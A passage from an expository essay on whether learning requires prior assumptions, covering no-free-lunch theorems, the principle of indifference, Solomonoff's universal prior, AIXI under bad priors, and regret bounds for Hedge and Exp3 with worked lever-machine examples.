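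Past success can still be very good evidence for a learner with a suitable prior. A player who began with a modest suspicion that all the machines are alike would be nearly certain of it after nine of them had behaved alike. But she could not have got that initial suspicion from the nine machines alone.

### Evolution from a uniform start

The ancestors of all living things presumably knew nothing, yet their descendants learn quite well. Evolution therefore seems to start with no assumptions and end with good ones. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea with a toy model.

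1. The population is infinite, and each creature has genes that fix its output for every input from 0 to 18. At the start, all functions are equally common.
2. Each day brings one input. A creature survives if its output equals the input, so the correct function is f₁.
3. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. One creature in 19 survives each day, which leaves one in 6,859.
4. Day four brings a new input, such as 0.

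Every survivor now gives the right outputs for 4, 8 and 11, so they would all survive if day four brought one of these inputs again. But their outputs for 0 are still spread evenly over the 19 possibilities, so only one in 19 survives that input, the same fraction as on the first day. The population has not become any better at handling new inputs. Selection works here just as Bayes's rule does on a uniform prior, because it removes the functions that fail and leaves the others in their original proportions.

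A small bias at the start changes the outcome. Suppose that 1 per cent of the original creatures compute f₁ and the rest are spread evenly as before. All of that 1 per cent survive the first three days, compared with one in 6,859 of the others. Creatures that compute f₁ therefore make up about 98.6 per cent of the population on day four, and nearly all of the population survives the new input.

Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution had this kind of bias. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so functions that simple circuits can compute probably occurred more often from the beginning. They develop this idea into a version of the universal prior that gives more weight to functions that are easy to reach from what a learner already has.

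No creature in the model has a premise, since each one only produces the outputs fixed by its genes. The bias that lets the population do better than chance lies in how common each kind of creature is. The model therefore supports the claim that learning requires assumptions in the broad sense, but it does not show that a learner has to represent them.

### Real problems are not uniform

Critics soon objected that the world does not present every possible problem equally often. Wolpert agrees, and he thinks this is why some methods work better than others in practice. But he replies that nobody can choose a method from this fact alone. For example, the device that pulls whichever lever won last does well on a machine where the same lever tends to keep winning, and badly on one where the winning lever usually changes. Neither machine is uniform, but they require opposite methods. Wolpert also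 proved that all methods again perform equally well when averaged over all possible priors.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over all priors raises the same problem again, since Wolpert has not explained why all priors should count equally. They think his critics were wrong to accept the burden of proof, because if he claims that all methods are equivalent, he should justify the weighting that makes them so. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that he uses the uniform prior as a mathematical tool for comparing methods and does not claim that it describes the world or expresses our ignorance of it. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but it weakens the claim that all methods are equally good. Without a reason to care about the uniform average, a tie on it does not make cross-validation and its opposite equally sensible.

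The objection does not apply to another result, because that result involves no averaging. For any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof in *Solomonoff Induction* for predictors that are computer programs, based on a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Applied to the levers, the proof goes as follows.

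1. Before each round, run the predictor to see what probability it gives each lever.
2. Make the lever with the lower probability pay, or the left one if they are equal.
3. Repeat this in every round. The predictor never gives the winning lever a probability above one half.
4. These steps are themselves a computer program, so another program can follow them and predict every round correctly.

So no such predictor succeeds in every case where some other program does. Some methods can still be strictly better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe work by the philosopher Gordon Belot, who studied several standards of success at predicting endless sequences. Under these standards, no method is best, because every method has a rival that succeeds wherever the method does and in other cases too.

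### Justified relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main objection is that the theorems treat a learning method as something that turns data alone into conclusions, whereas many standard methods also require a model, meaning a set of candidate hypotheses that the user supplies. Bayes's rule, for instance, gives no answer until someone provides a prior. Empirical risk minimisation picks the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest errors on the data.

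Suppose the user supplies the 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀, and the true function is one of them. Outputs at two different inputs identify it, so minimising errors gives the right output at all 17 other inputs. Maximising errors instead gives a function that is wrong at both observed inputs and at least 16 of the other 17, because two different functions in this family agree at no more than one input. The same holds if the user supplies the family that contains f₂ and the true function belongs to that family. Minimising errors is therefore better than maximising them under either model, and we can prove this without knowing which model is right.

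This is a good reply to the claim that all standard methods lack justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation in a similar way. But no model has an absolute justification of its own, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) points out. A user who supplies the family containing f₂ when the truth is f₁ will minimise errors correctly and still get most unseen cases wrong.

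The reply therefore puts the assumption in the model and leaves the method general. This is practical because researchers can state a model, argue about it and replace it, and a claim about one problem is easier to defend than one about the whole universe. But an agent still has to get a model from somewhere, and if it learns one from earlier data, it needs a further assumption, as the player did with her nine machines.

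### Comparisons with a winner

Some learners can still do better than others on average, even if no function is more likely than any other. The counting proof treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Suppose instead that the penalty is the distance between the prediction and the true output. For an unseen input in the 19-value example, a learner who always answers 9 has an average penalty of 90/19, or about 4.7, over all the functions that fit. A learner who always answers 0 has an average penalty of 9. Answering 9 is better, but this has nothing to do with learning, since 9 would be better whatever the learner had observed.

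Self-play, in which players compete to produce a champion, is a more interesting exception. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) reports that Wolpert and Macready proved in 2005 that the no-free-lunch theorems do not hold for self-play. A small example shows how one training method can be better than another.

A trainer must name a champion from three candidate strategies, A, B and C. She may watch two games first, and she succeeds if her champion would beat both of two opponents. Each of the six possible games is a win or a loss for the candidate, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of results. Two trainers begin by playing A against the first opponent. If A wins, both play A against the second opponent, and they name A if it wins again and B if it loses. If A loses its first game, they do different things.

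- The careless trainer plays A against the second opponent anyway and then names B.
- The careful trainer plays B against the first opponent. She names B if it wins and C if it loses.

The careless trainer succeeds in 28 of the 64 cases. The careful trainer succeeds in those 28 and four others, so her method is at least as good in every case. This conclusion requires no assumption about which results are likely.

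The careful trainer has an advantage because she knows what a champion has to do. Once A has lost a game, another game with A can't help her. But she has not learned to predict games that nobody has played. If B beats the first opponent, B beats the second in exactly half of the sets of results that remain possible. Her advantage therefore doesn't refute the claim that predicting unseen cases requires an assumption, but it shows that an agent that has a goal and knows the rules can sometimes choose a better way to act without any view of which outcomes are likely.

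Wolpert also counts some methods of combining predictors as free lunches. Whatever sequence of events occurs, these methods limit a learner's regret, which is how much more it loses than the best predictor in a fixed group. Sterkenburg likewise notes that free lunches are possible if the standard of success is weak enough. Low regret is such a standard, because a learner can meet it even when every predictor in the group does badly.

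## Is there a neutral assumption to start from?

A regret bound compares a learner only with a chosen group of predictors, so one might try to include every possible predictor and favour none. The traditional rule for favouring none is the principle of indifference, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes. By this rule, someone with no reason to prefer one possibility to another should give them all the same probability.

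We have already seen that a learner who gives every function the same probability cannot generalise. A defender of indifference could accept that as a consequence of real ignorance. But the rule also gives several different answers to the same question, which is harder to accept.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with a factory that makes cubes. Suppose the sides can be any length up to 2 metres, and we know nothing else about the factory. The probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 metre then depends on which quantity we spread the probability over evenly.

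| Quantity | Full range | Range if the side is at most 1 m | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 m | 0 to 1 m | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 m² | 0 to 1 m² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 m³ | 0 to 1 m³ | 1/8 |

Each row describes the same cubes and treats all cases alike. The laws of probability give no reason to prefer one row over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, length, area and volume all satisfy the standard axioms of probability once scaled to total 1.

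The lever game has the same problem. Two players can both start out indifferent between left and right, one by treating every proportion of left payouts as equally likely and the other by treating every sequence of payouts as equally likely. After 90 left payouts in a row, the first player gives left a probability of 91/92, or about 0.99. The second still gives it one half, and would do so after any run of payouts.

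Not everyone accepts that there is a paradox. The blog post *All Of The Supposed Paradoxes About The Principle Of Indifference Are Bogus*, which discusses the cube factory, holds that the principle follows from the symmetry of logical constants. But a defender of the principle still has to choose a row of the table, and the usual ways of choosing one rely on further information or assumptions.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that a prior should stay the same when we turn a problem into an equivalent one, for example by measuring in feet instead of metres. For a quantity such as length, this leads to a prior that gives every doubling the same probability. Suppose the sides range from half a metre to 2 metres. That range contains two doublings, one below 1 metre and one above, so the probability of a side of at most 1 metre is 1/2. The area of a face then goes through four doublings, two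 of them below 1 square metre, and the volume goes through six, three of them below 1 cubic metre, so all three quantities give 1/2. But van Fraassen's factory has no smallest cube, so there are infinitely many doublings between 0 and 1, and they cannot all have the same positive probability. Using this prior also requires assuming that the scale makes no difference, which is a view about the factory.

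Another suggestion is to spread the probability evenly over whichever quantity explains the others. That quantity is length if a saw cuts each cube to a random length, and volume if a foundry pours a random amount of metal into each mould. This is sensible advice, but following it requires knowing how the factory works.

### Weighting every program

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a different starting point. He considered every computer program that could produce the data, instead of dividing up the possibilities by length or area. There are infinitely many such programs, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite, and he gave more weight to shorter ones.

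In the standard version, a program of n bits has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. No program can be the beginning of another, so the same series of tosses never produces two different programs, and the weights add up to at most 1. The result is a universal prior, which gives some weight to every hypothesis a program can express.

To see what such a prior can achieve, let x be the whole record of payouts so far. Let μᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to that record, and let wᵢ be the weight of predictor i. The mixture of all the predictors gives the record the probability

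M(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

We score each predictor by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. A predictor that gave the winning lever a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit in that round, and one that gave it 1/4 loses 2 bits. One that was certain and right loses nothing. A predictor's losses add up to −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole record, so the mixture's regret has a simple limit.

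1. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is wᵢμᵢ(x). So M(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x).
2. Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality, so −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.
3. The left side is the mixture's total loss, and −log₂ μᵢ(x) is the total loss of predictor i. So the mixture loses at most −log₂ wᵢ more than predictor i.

Suppose a 20-bit program predicts that the payouts will alternate between left and right. Its weight is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than the program does over any number of rounds. If the machine really does alternate, the program loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits in total. It loses at least 1 bit in every round where it gives the winning lever a probability of one half or less, so there can be at most 20 such rounds, even in a game of a million. The even-handed learner that used Laplace's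 rule never learned the alternation.

Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses in which the mixture might be universal. One is universal reliability, which means that its probabilities converge to the true ones whenever a computable process produces the data. The mixture over all computable predictors has this property, but anyone who relies on it must assume that nature is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature is not bound by the statistician's computational limits.

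The mixture is universally optimal if it does nearly as well as every available method, whatever happens. The regret bound seems to establish this, because it holds for every possible record. If people can use only methods that a computer could carry out, no method they can use could do much better than the mixture. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defended induction similarly, arguing that it succeeds whenever success is possible.

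### Faith in two things

Yudkowsky relied on this kind of learning in *You only need faith in two things* (2013), a short post about whether people who trust science rely on faith as religious people do. He claimed that people need to take only two things on trust. One is that "induction works" has a prior probability that is not "super-exponentially tiny". The other is that a single large ordinal is well-ordered. Ordinals extend counting beyond the finite numbers, and an ordinal is well-ordered if every descending sequence below it ends. Believing this about a suitable ordinal usually amounts to trusting a mathematical system. Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent relies on such an assumption.

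The anti-inductive player, whose losses only made it more confident, illustrates the claim about induction. It gave no weight to the opposite view. Suppose it had instead given an inductive hypothesis a probability of one in a million. On a streaky machine, the inductive hypothesis gives the winning lever a probability of 0.9 in each round, and the anti-inductive one gives it 0.1, so each round multiplies the odds in favour of induction by nine. After seven rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, and induction is the more probable hypothesis. Even if the player had started with a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1,050 rounds would be enough. But starting from one in 10 to the power 10³⁰, it would need more rounds than anyone could play.

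This is a good answer to a mind that merely leans strongly against induction. But one commenter objected that "the sun rises every day" and "the sun rises every day until 22 March 2015" gave the same probability to everything anyone had observed by 2013. The universal prior does favour the simpler hypothesis, because a program needs extra bits to specify a date. If the date takes 20 bits, the simpler hypothesis starts about a million times more probable, and no observation before that date can change the ratio. So a small probability that "induction works" is not enough unless the learner also has a view of which regularities to expect.

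Other commenters thought Yudkowsky's list was too short. One added that a person has to trust her memory and calculations, which are both imperfect. Another added that she has to want something, since someone who wants nothing is unlikely to use induction.

### The contrarian machine

No computer can run the mixture over all computable predictors. If the mixture were a program, the contrarian machine from Putnam's argument could run it and then pay on whichever lever the mixture rated less likely.

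1. The contrarian machine would then be a program too, and so would a predictor that works out its payouts in advance. Suppose this predictor is 200 bits long.
2. The predictor is always right and loses nothing. By the regret bound, the mixture's total loss is at most 200 bits.
3. But the mixture never gives the winning lever a probability above one half, so it loses at least 1 bit in every round. After 201 rounds it has lost at least 201 bits.

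This is a contradiction, so the mixture cannot be a program. Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required a universal method to detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, and showed that no method can meet both requirements. Someone with a computable mixture could add the contrarian's payouts as another hypothesis, but the enlarged mixture would be a new program with its own contrarian machine. Similarly, adding an axiom that states a system's consistency gives a new system that cannot prove its own consistency.

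One obstacle is that no program can pick out exactly those programs that always deliver a prediction. In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's approach rigorous by also including programs that may get stuck. A computer can list all the programs in this larger set and, by running more of them for longer, approximate the new mixture's M(x) with estimates that never decrease.

The predicted probability that left pays next is a ratio, M(x followed by left) divided by M(x). As the estimates of both numbers rise, the ratio can go up or down, so the user never knows how close it is to its final value. She has to stop refining the estimates at some point to make a prediction in time. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and loses its universality. If no program can make that decision, people cannot follow the method.

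### Whose programs are short?

Weighting programs by length also requires choosing a programming language. A pattern that takes 20 bits in one language may take 1,000 in another. Any universal language can run programs written in any other by adding an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so the shortest program for a pattern grows by at most the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the regret against our 20-bit program is at most 1,020 bits in the other language. That is very little over ten million rounds, but the bound isn't useful over the first 100, when tossing a coin would lose only 100 bits.

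This brings back the problem of "grue". Someone could design a machine on which predictions about grue emeralds have shorter programs than predictions about green ones. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior favours simplicity in some language, because one can always invent a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the hypotheses that the prior makes most probable. The rule "prefer simple hypotheses" therefore excludes nothing until someone has chosen the language.

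Attempts to find a natural machine have not succeeded. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes one by Markus Müller, who imagined moving randomly between machines, with a higher chance of moving to those that need a shorter interpreter. He hoped to weight each machine by how often the process visits it in the long run, but no stable long-run distribution exists. One could instead accept only machines with a short interpreter on some reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

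### Starting from what one already has

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up the search for absolute simplicity. They favour programs accessible from an agent's information vantage point, by which they mean all the information the agent already has or can look up.

Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone can specify it by writing out the whole play, supplying a compressed file, or giving a command that downloads it. For a reader who knows where to find a copy, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. The text is the same in each case, but that reader can get it much more easily than someone with no library or internet connection.

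Formally, they give a universal machine access to an oracle, a store of background information that any program may consult. If the store contains the internet, a short program can download a programming language, a dataset and a pretrained model, and combine them into a very good predictor. They still weight programs by length, but the length excludes anything a program can fetch. Any better programming language that is available is already in the store, so the choice of underlying machine matters much less.

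They then prove a more informative regret bound. The mixture's regret against any predictor is at most the information about the data that the predictor's code contains and the store does not, plus a constant that depends only on the underlying machine. Suppose a fair coin decides 1,000 rounds at the levers. A predictor with a list of the results loses nothing, while the mixture loses about 1,000 bits, which is the amount of information in the list. Nobody could have got that list without knowing the results. If another predictor's code contains 1,000 random bits, a bound based on program length would allow the mixture to lose another 1,000 bits against it. The new bound does not, because those bits contain no information about the payouts.

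More background information does not always help. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. One of its books lists next year's payouts perfectly, but directions for finding that book would be about as long as the book itself.

The proposal gives a reasonable answer to which language to use, since it makes sense for an agent to start from what it has. But a vantage point is not neutral. In the paper's account, an engineer determines an AI's vantage point by building the system and deciding what it can access, and the engineer has a vantage point of her own. A vantage point is also mostly not a premise, because a working terminal and a shelf of books affect which predictions an agent finds easy to make, whether or not the agent represents any proposition about them.

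Sterkenburg objects instead that the ideal gives little guidance to anyone building a learner. The universal prior is special because it is universally reliable, and no computable approximation is. Any computable method also counts as an approximation of the ideal if the machine and time limit are chosen to fit it, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable method. He thinks the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. He also doubts that the mathematics supports Occam's razor. The proof of the regret bound requires only that every predictor have positive weight, and it works equally well if a few long programs have more weight than most short ones.

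He concludes that every method a computer can run has a restrictive bias, which suits some situations and not others. Researchers should therefore find out what their method's bias is and when it is appropriate.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Sterkenburg that the mixture is incomputable and that every learner needs a bias, but they disagree about whether the ideal is still useful. They think it provides a baseline for judging real systems and that modern AI models may roughly approximate it, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. If Sterkenburg is right, "approximate" means little here until someone specifies the machine and the limits on computing time. The vantage point partly specifies the machine. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between computing time and accuracy to future work, so Sterkenburg's point still holds for any learner that must predict by a deadline.

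### When the prior decides what the agent sees

All of these guarantees are for predictors, which see the next payout whatever they predicted, but an agent's actions affect what it observes. AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises expected reward, uses a universal prior over computable environments. Leike and Hutter show that a poor choice of universal prior can make AIXI perform very badly.

One of their examples is the indifference prior, which they construct for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, m. Each environment under this prior comes with a list of m coin tosses. The environment receives the agent's chosen action on heads and the opposite action on tails.

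Suppose AIXI plays a single round and would otherwise think that left yields a token with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Under the indifference prior, each pull has an even chance of being swapped. Pulling left therefore yields a token with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5, and so does pulling right. Learning doesn't help AIXI in a longer game, because the tosses are independent and finding out about one swap doesn't help it predict the next. Every policy has the same expected reward over all m steps, so every policy is optimal.

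This agent's goal is to get tokens, and it gives some probability to every computable environment, but it has no reason to prefer either lever. Like the guest with the bowl of sweets, it can only pick one arbitrarily. To choose between them purposefully, it also needs a prior under which its actions make a difference.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the construction is artificial. Every program on the machine that produces this prior is longer than m bits, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

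### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior makes AIXI follow almost any rule we like. To build this prior, we choose a computable policy, such as "always pull left", and a small number ε, then mix two worlds.

- **The ordinary world** behaves as AIXI's usual universal prior predicts.
- **The punishing world** behaves in exactly the same way as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure from it, every reward is 0 for ever.

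The punishing world has 1/ε times as much weight as the ordinary one. If ε = 0.1, the agent assigns the punishing world a probability of 1/(1 + 0.1), about 0.909, and the ordinary world a probability of 0.1/(1 + 0.1), about 0.091.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected rewards. If the agent departs from the policy, it gets 0 in the punishing world and at most 1 in the ordinary one, so the value of departing is at most 0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091. Following the policy has the same value in both worlds. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a value of more than 0.1 from doing so.

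Suppose left pays in 20 per cent of rounds and right in the other 80, and a token is a reward of 1. Once the agent has learned how often left pays, it expects 0.2 from pulling left. Even if it is sure that right pays 80 per cent of the time in the ordinary world, it expects only 0.091 × 0.8, or about 0.073, from pulling right. So it pulls left for ever and wins 20 per cent of rounds, while someone who chooses by tossing a coin wins half. Leike and Hutter give a similar example in which AIXI predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

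The agent follows Bayes's rule perfectly, yet experience does not correct its mistake. While it pulls left, both worlds give the same probability to everything it sees. If the record so far had a probability of 0.001 in each world, the new probability of the punishing world would be

(0.909 × 0.001) / (0.909 × 0.001 + 0.091 × 0.001) = 0.909

which is where it started. After a million rounds it is still 0.909. The agent could find out the truth by pulling right once, but its prior makes that look like a terrible idea. It does become very good at predicting how many tokens it will win by pulling left.

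The village that avoids a certain mushroom could be in the same position. If the mushroom is harmless, nobody will find out as long as everyone follows the custom.

The biased learner at the levers, which began by giving left a probability of 0.9, lost nearly all of its bias within 1,000 rounds because every round gave evidence about both levers, whichever one it pulled. For a pure predictor, even the dogmatic prior would do little harm. It gives the ordinary world a weight of 1/11, so by the regret bound, the predictor's total loss is at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, higher than with the ordinary prior. At the levers, the same prior reduces the agent's earnings by an average of 0.6 tokens per round.

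Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the machine behind it unnatural, but requiring short interpreters would not reliably rule that machine out. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to run programs for the ordinary machine. To run programs for the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs only a fixed overhead and descriptions of ε and the favoured policy, and a policy such as "always pull left" has a very short description.

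### Optimal by which standard?

Pareto optimality does not depend on a prior, but it cannot be used to condemn such a policy, because every policy meets it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and in 2015 he and Jan Leike proved that every other policy is too.

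No policy can do at least as well as the brick that hangs from the left lever in every environment and better in some. A rival that did better somewhere would have to pull right at some point where the brick would pull left. Some environment leads up to that point and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the policy pulls left and 0 forever if it pulls right. The brick does better than the rival there. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and every policy has them.

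The careful trainer could beat the careless one in every case because the candidates' results did not depend on which games she watched. If the world can respond in any computable way to what an agent does, no policy can beat another in every case.

Another standard is Legg–Hutter intelligence, which averages a policy's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if the test uses the same prior as AIXI. But with a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test with a different prior. On a suitably chosen test, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine.

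### Exploring against one's own judgement

The dogmatic agent would recover if something made it pull right occasionally. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. In every computable environment, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. This holds whichever universal machine is used to define the prior.

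*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves a related result for Thompson sampling. An agent using this method draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that environment were real, and then draws again. Suppose the agent at the levers believes in the punishing world with probability 10/11 and otherwise in a world where right pays more. Each draw has a 1/11 chance of making it try the right lever. Its chance of having tried it is about 61 per cent after 10 draws and about 99 per cent after 50. If it wins a token there, it knows it is not in the punishing world.

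This kind of exploration comes from a disposition the designer added, not from the agent's prior and goal. The agent calculates that pulling right is worth 0.073 and pulling left is worth 0.2, so each experiment looks like a mistake, but the disposition sometimes overrides the calculation. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it judges very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

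These guarantees are also weaker than they sound, because they compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. If the right lever really does switch off all rewards for good, an explorer will eventually pull it and get nothing from then on. No agent could do better from that position, so the explorer still counts as optimal. To show that the average regret of Thompson sampling falls to zero, Leike has to assume that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

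## Can an agent do well while assuming nothing about its world?

The guarantees for exploring agents hold only if the environment is computable or lets the agent recover from mistakes. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning, provides guarantees that hold for every possible sequence of events, including one chosen by an opponent to hurt the agent. These guarantees are the strongest counterexample to the claim that an agent needs a view of what each action will do.

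### Hedge

Suppose a player at the levers has several advisers, each of whom names a lever before every round. An adviser may be a person, a program or a fixed rule. The player does not know how the advisers choose or how the machine works. To decide whom to follow, she can use the Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. It belongs to a family of methods called multiplicative weights.

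1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an adviser at random, with a probability equal to that adviser's share of the total weight, and pull the lever that adviser named.
3. See which lever pays. An adviser who named it has a loss of 0, and an adviser who named the other has a loss of 1.
4. Multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss) and return to step 2. The learning rate η is a positive number that sets how severely a mistake counts.

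Ada always says left and Ben always says right. The player sets η to about 0.69, so each mistake halves an adviser's weight. The machine pays out on the right in the first two rounds and on the left in the third.

| Round | Weights (Ada, Ben) | Chance of pulling left | Chance of pulling right | Lever that pays | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | right | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | right | 1/3 |
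| 3 | 1/4, 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | left | 4/5 |

The player's expected loss over the three rounds is about 1.63. Ben made one mistake and Ada made two, so the player's regret against the better adviser is about 0.63. The player's weights are now 1/4 for Ada and 1/2 for Ben, and in round 4 she will pull right with probability 2/3.

### The bound

With N advisers, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, a suitable learning rate limits the player's expected regret to √((T/2) ln N). The proof tracks the advisers' total weight, which starts at N. Let H be the player's total expected loss and Lᵢ the total loss of adviser i.

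1. At the end, adviser i has a weight of e^(−ηLᵢ), so the total weight is at least that large.
2. If the player's expected loss in a round is h, the total weight shrinks in that round to at most e^(−ηh + η²/8) times its previous size. This follows from a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. After T rounds, the total is therefore at most N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8).
3. Combining the two, e^(−ηLᵢ) ≤ N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives H − Lᵢ ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
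4. The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N).

No step refers to how the payouts are produced. For 10 advisers and 1,000 rounds, the bound is √(500 × 2.303), or about 34. With 1,000 advisers it rises only to about 59. With 10 advisers and a million rounds it is about 1,073, or roughly one for every thousand rounds. The bound applies to expected losses, and luck in the random choices typically moves the actual total by no more than about 16 over 1,000 rounds.

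Suppose Ada and Ben are among the 10 advisers. In each round, one or the other is right, so the better of the two makes at most 500 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, and the player's expected loss is at most 534 whatever the machine does. If a third adviser makes only 100 mistakes, the player's expected loss is at most 134. She accepts the risk of doing slightly worse than a coin-tosser in order to do nearly as well as her best adviser, without knowing in advance who that is.

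The proof resembles the one for the universal prior's regret bound, which also compares a sum with one of its terms. Sterkenburg explains the connection in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. If the advisers give probabilities and the player scores them by log loss, a learning rate of 1 gives the same weights as Bayes's rule with equal priors.

### Why the player has to randomise

A simpler rule is to follow whichever adviser has made the fewest mistakes so far. It often works well, but it can fail badly when the lead keeps changing. Suppose the player follows Ada when there is a tie, and the machine pays right, left, right, left. In round 1 the player follows Ada and loses. Ben now leads, so the player follows him in round 2 and loses again. The advisers are then tied, and the cycle repeats. The player loses every round, even though Ada and Ben are each right half the time.

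Every deterministic method has this weakness.

1. A deterministic method's next choice depends only on the record so far, so an opponent who knows the method can work it out.
2. In each round, the opponent makes the other lever pay. After T rounds, the method has made T mistakes.
3. "Always left" and "always right" make T mistakes between them, so one of them has made at most T/2.
4. The method's regret is therefore at least T/2.

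Over 1,000 rounds, that is a regret of at least 500, whereas Hedge guarantees an expected regret of at most about 19 against the same two advisers. An opponent who knows the player is using Hedge can calculate her probability of pulling each lever, but he can't predict which one she will pull. If he could see her choice before setting the machine, she too would lose every round.

The player wouldn't need to randomise if she could split a stake between the levers. In round 2 of the example, she would put a third on left and two-thirds on right. A forecaster who is allowed to announce "a two-thirds chance of right" can hedge in the same way. But an agent that has to choose one lever must act partly at random to get the guarantee, and it does so for a purpose, as in rock-paper-scissors.

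### What the player still assumes

The player needs no premise about how the machine works. She still relies on several things.

- **The pool of advisers.** If the payouts alternate and her only advisers are Ada and Ben, she will win about half the rounds at best. An adviser who predicts alternation would let her win nearly all of them.
- **The loss.** Something has to count as a mistake, and there has to be a limit on how bad one can be. If losses ranged from 0 to 1,000, the bound for 10 advisers and 1,000 rounds would be about 34,000.
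- **Feedback.** After each round she has to learn how every adviser did, including those she did not follow.
- **No irreversible mistakes.** Regret compares her with the advisers on the events that actually happened, and her own actions may have changed those events.

Regret can understate the harm of an irreversible mistake. Suppose a machine pays for pulling left in every round until someone pulls right, and then never pays again. With Ada and Ben as advisers, the player has an even chance of breaking it in round 1. If she does, the record shows both advisers losing every later round, so her regret against Ada is 1. The bound still holds, even though Ada would have won every round if she had played alone.

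The pool can't usefully include everything either. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of advice for 1,000 rounds. If each has its own adviser, one adviser will be right in every round, but the bound on the player's regret is about 589, which is worse than the 500 losses she would expect from tossing a coin. Hedge with this pool amounts to tossing a coin, for the same reason as in the counting proof about functions. The player's inductive bias therefore lies in her choice of pool and starting weights.

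Equal starting weights have a better justification here than the principle of indifference gave them for the cubes. The player has a weaker guarantee against an adviser who starts with a smaller share, so equal shares give the best single guarantee against all of them. This argument doesn't assume that the advisers are equally likely to be good. But the shares still depend on who counts as a separate adviser. Three copies of Ada would together have three times Ben's weight.

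### Seeing only the chosen result

If the machine has two levers and exactly one pays in each round, the player can tell from a single pull how every adviser did. If it has ten levers and any number of them may pay in a given round, she learns only the result of the one she pulls. Researchers call the second case an adversarial bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine.

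The player no longer knows the losses that Hedge needs, but she can estimate them. In a standard method called Exp3, she divides the loss of the lever she pulled by the probability of pulling it, and records a loss of 0 for the others. Suppose a lever that fails to pay has a loss of 1, and she pulls it with probability 0.1. She records 10 when she pulls it and 0 when she doesn't, so her estimate averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, which is the true loss. She then updates the weights as in Hedge.

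These estimates are right on average but vary a lot, so the guarantee is weaker. If the payouts do not depend on her earlier pulls, Exp3 has an expected regret of at most √(2TN ln N), where N is now the number of levers. For ten levers and 1,000 rounds this is about 215, compared with 34 when she sees every result. With 1,000 levers the formula gives more than 3,700, which is higher than any regret possible in 1,000 rounds.

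Randomising here also provides information. A player who always pulled the lever that looked best might never learn that another had improved, much as AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tests its belief in the punishing world.

### Reichenbach's vindication

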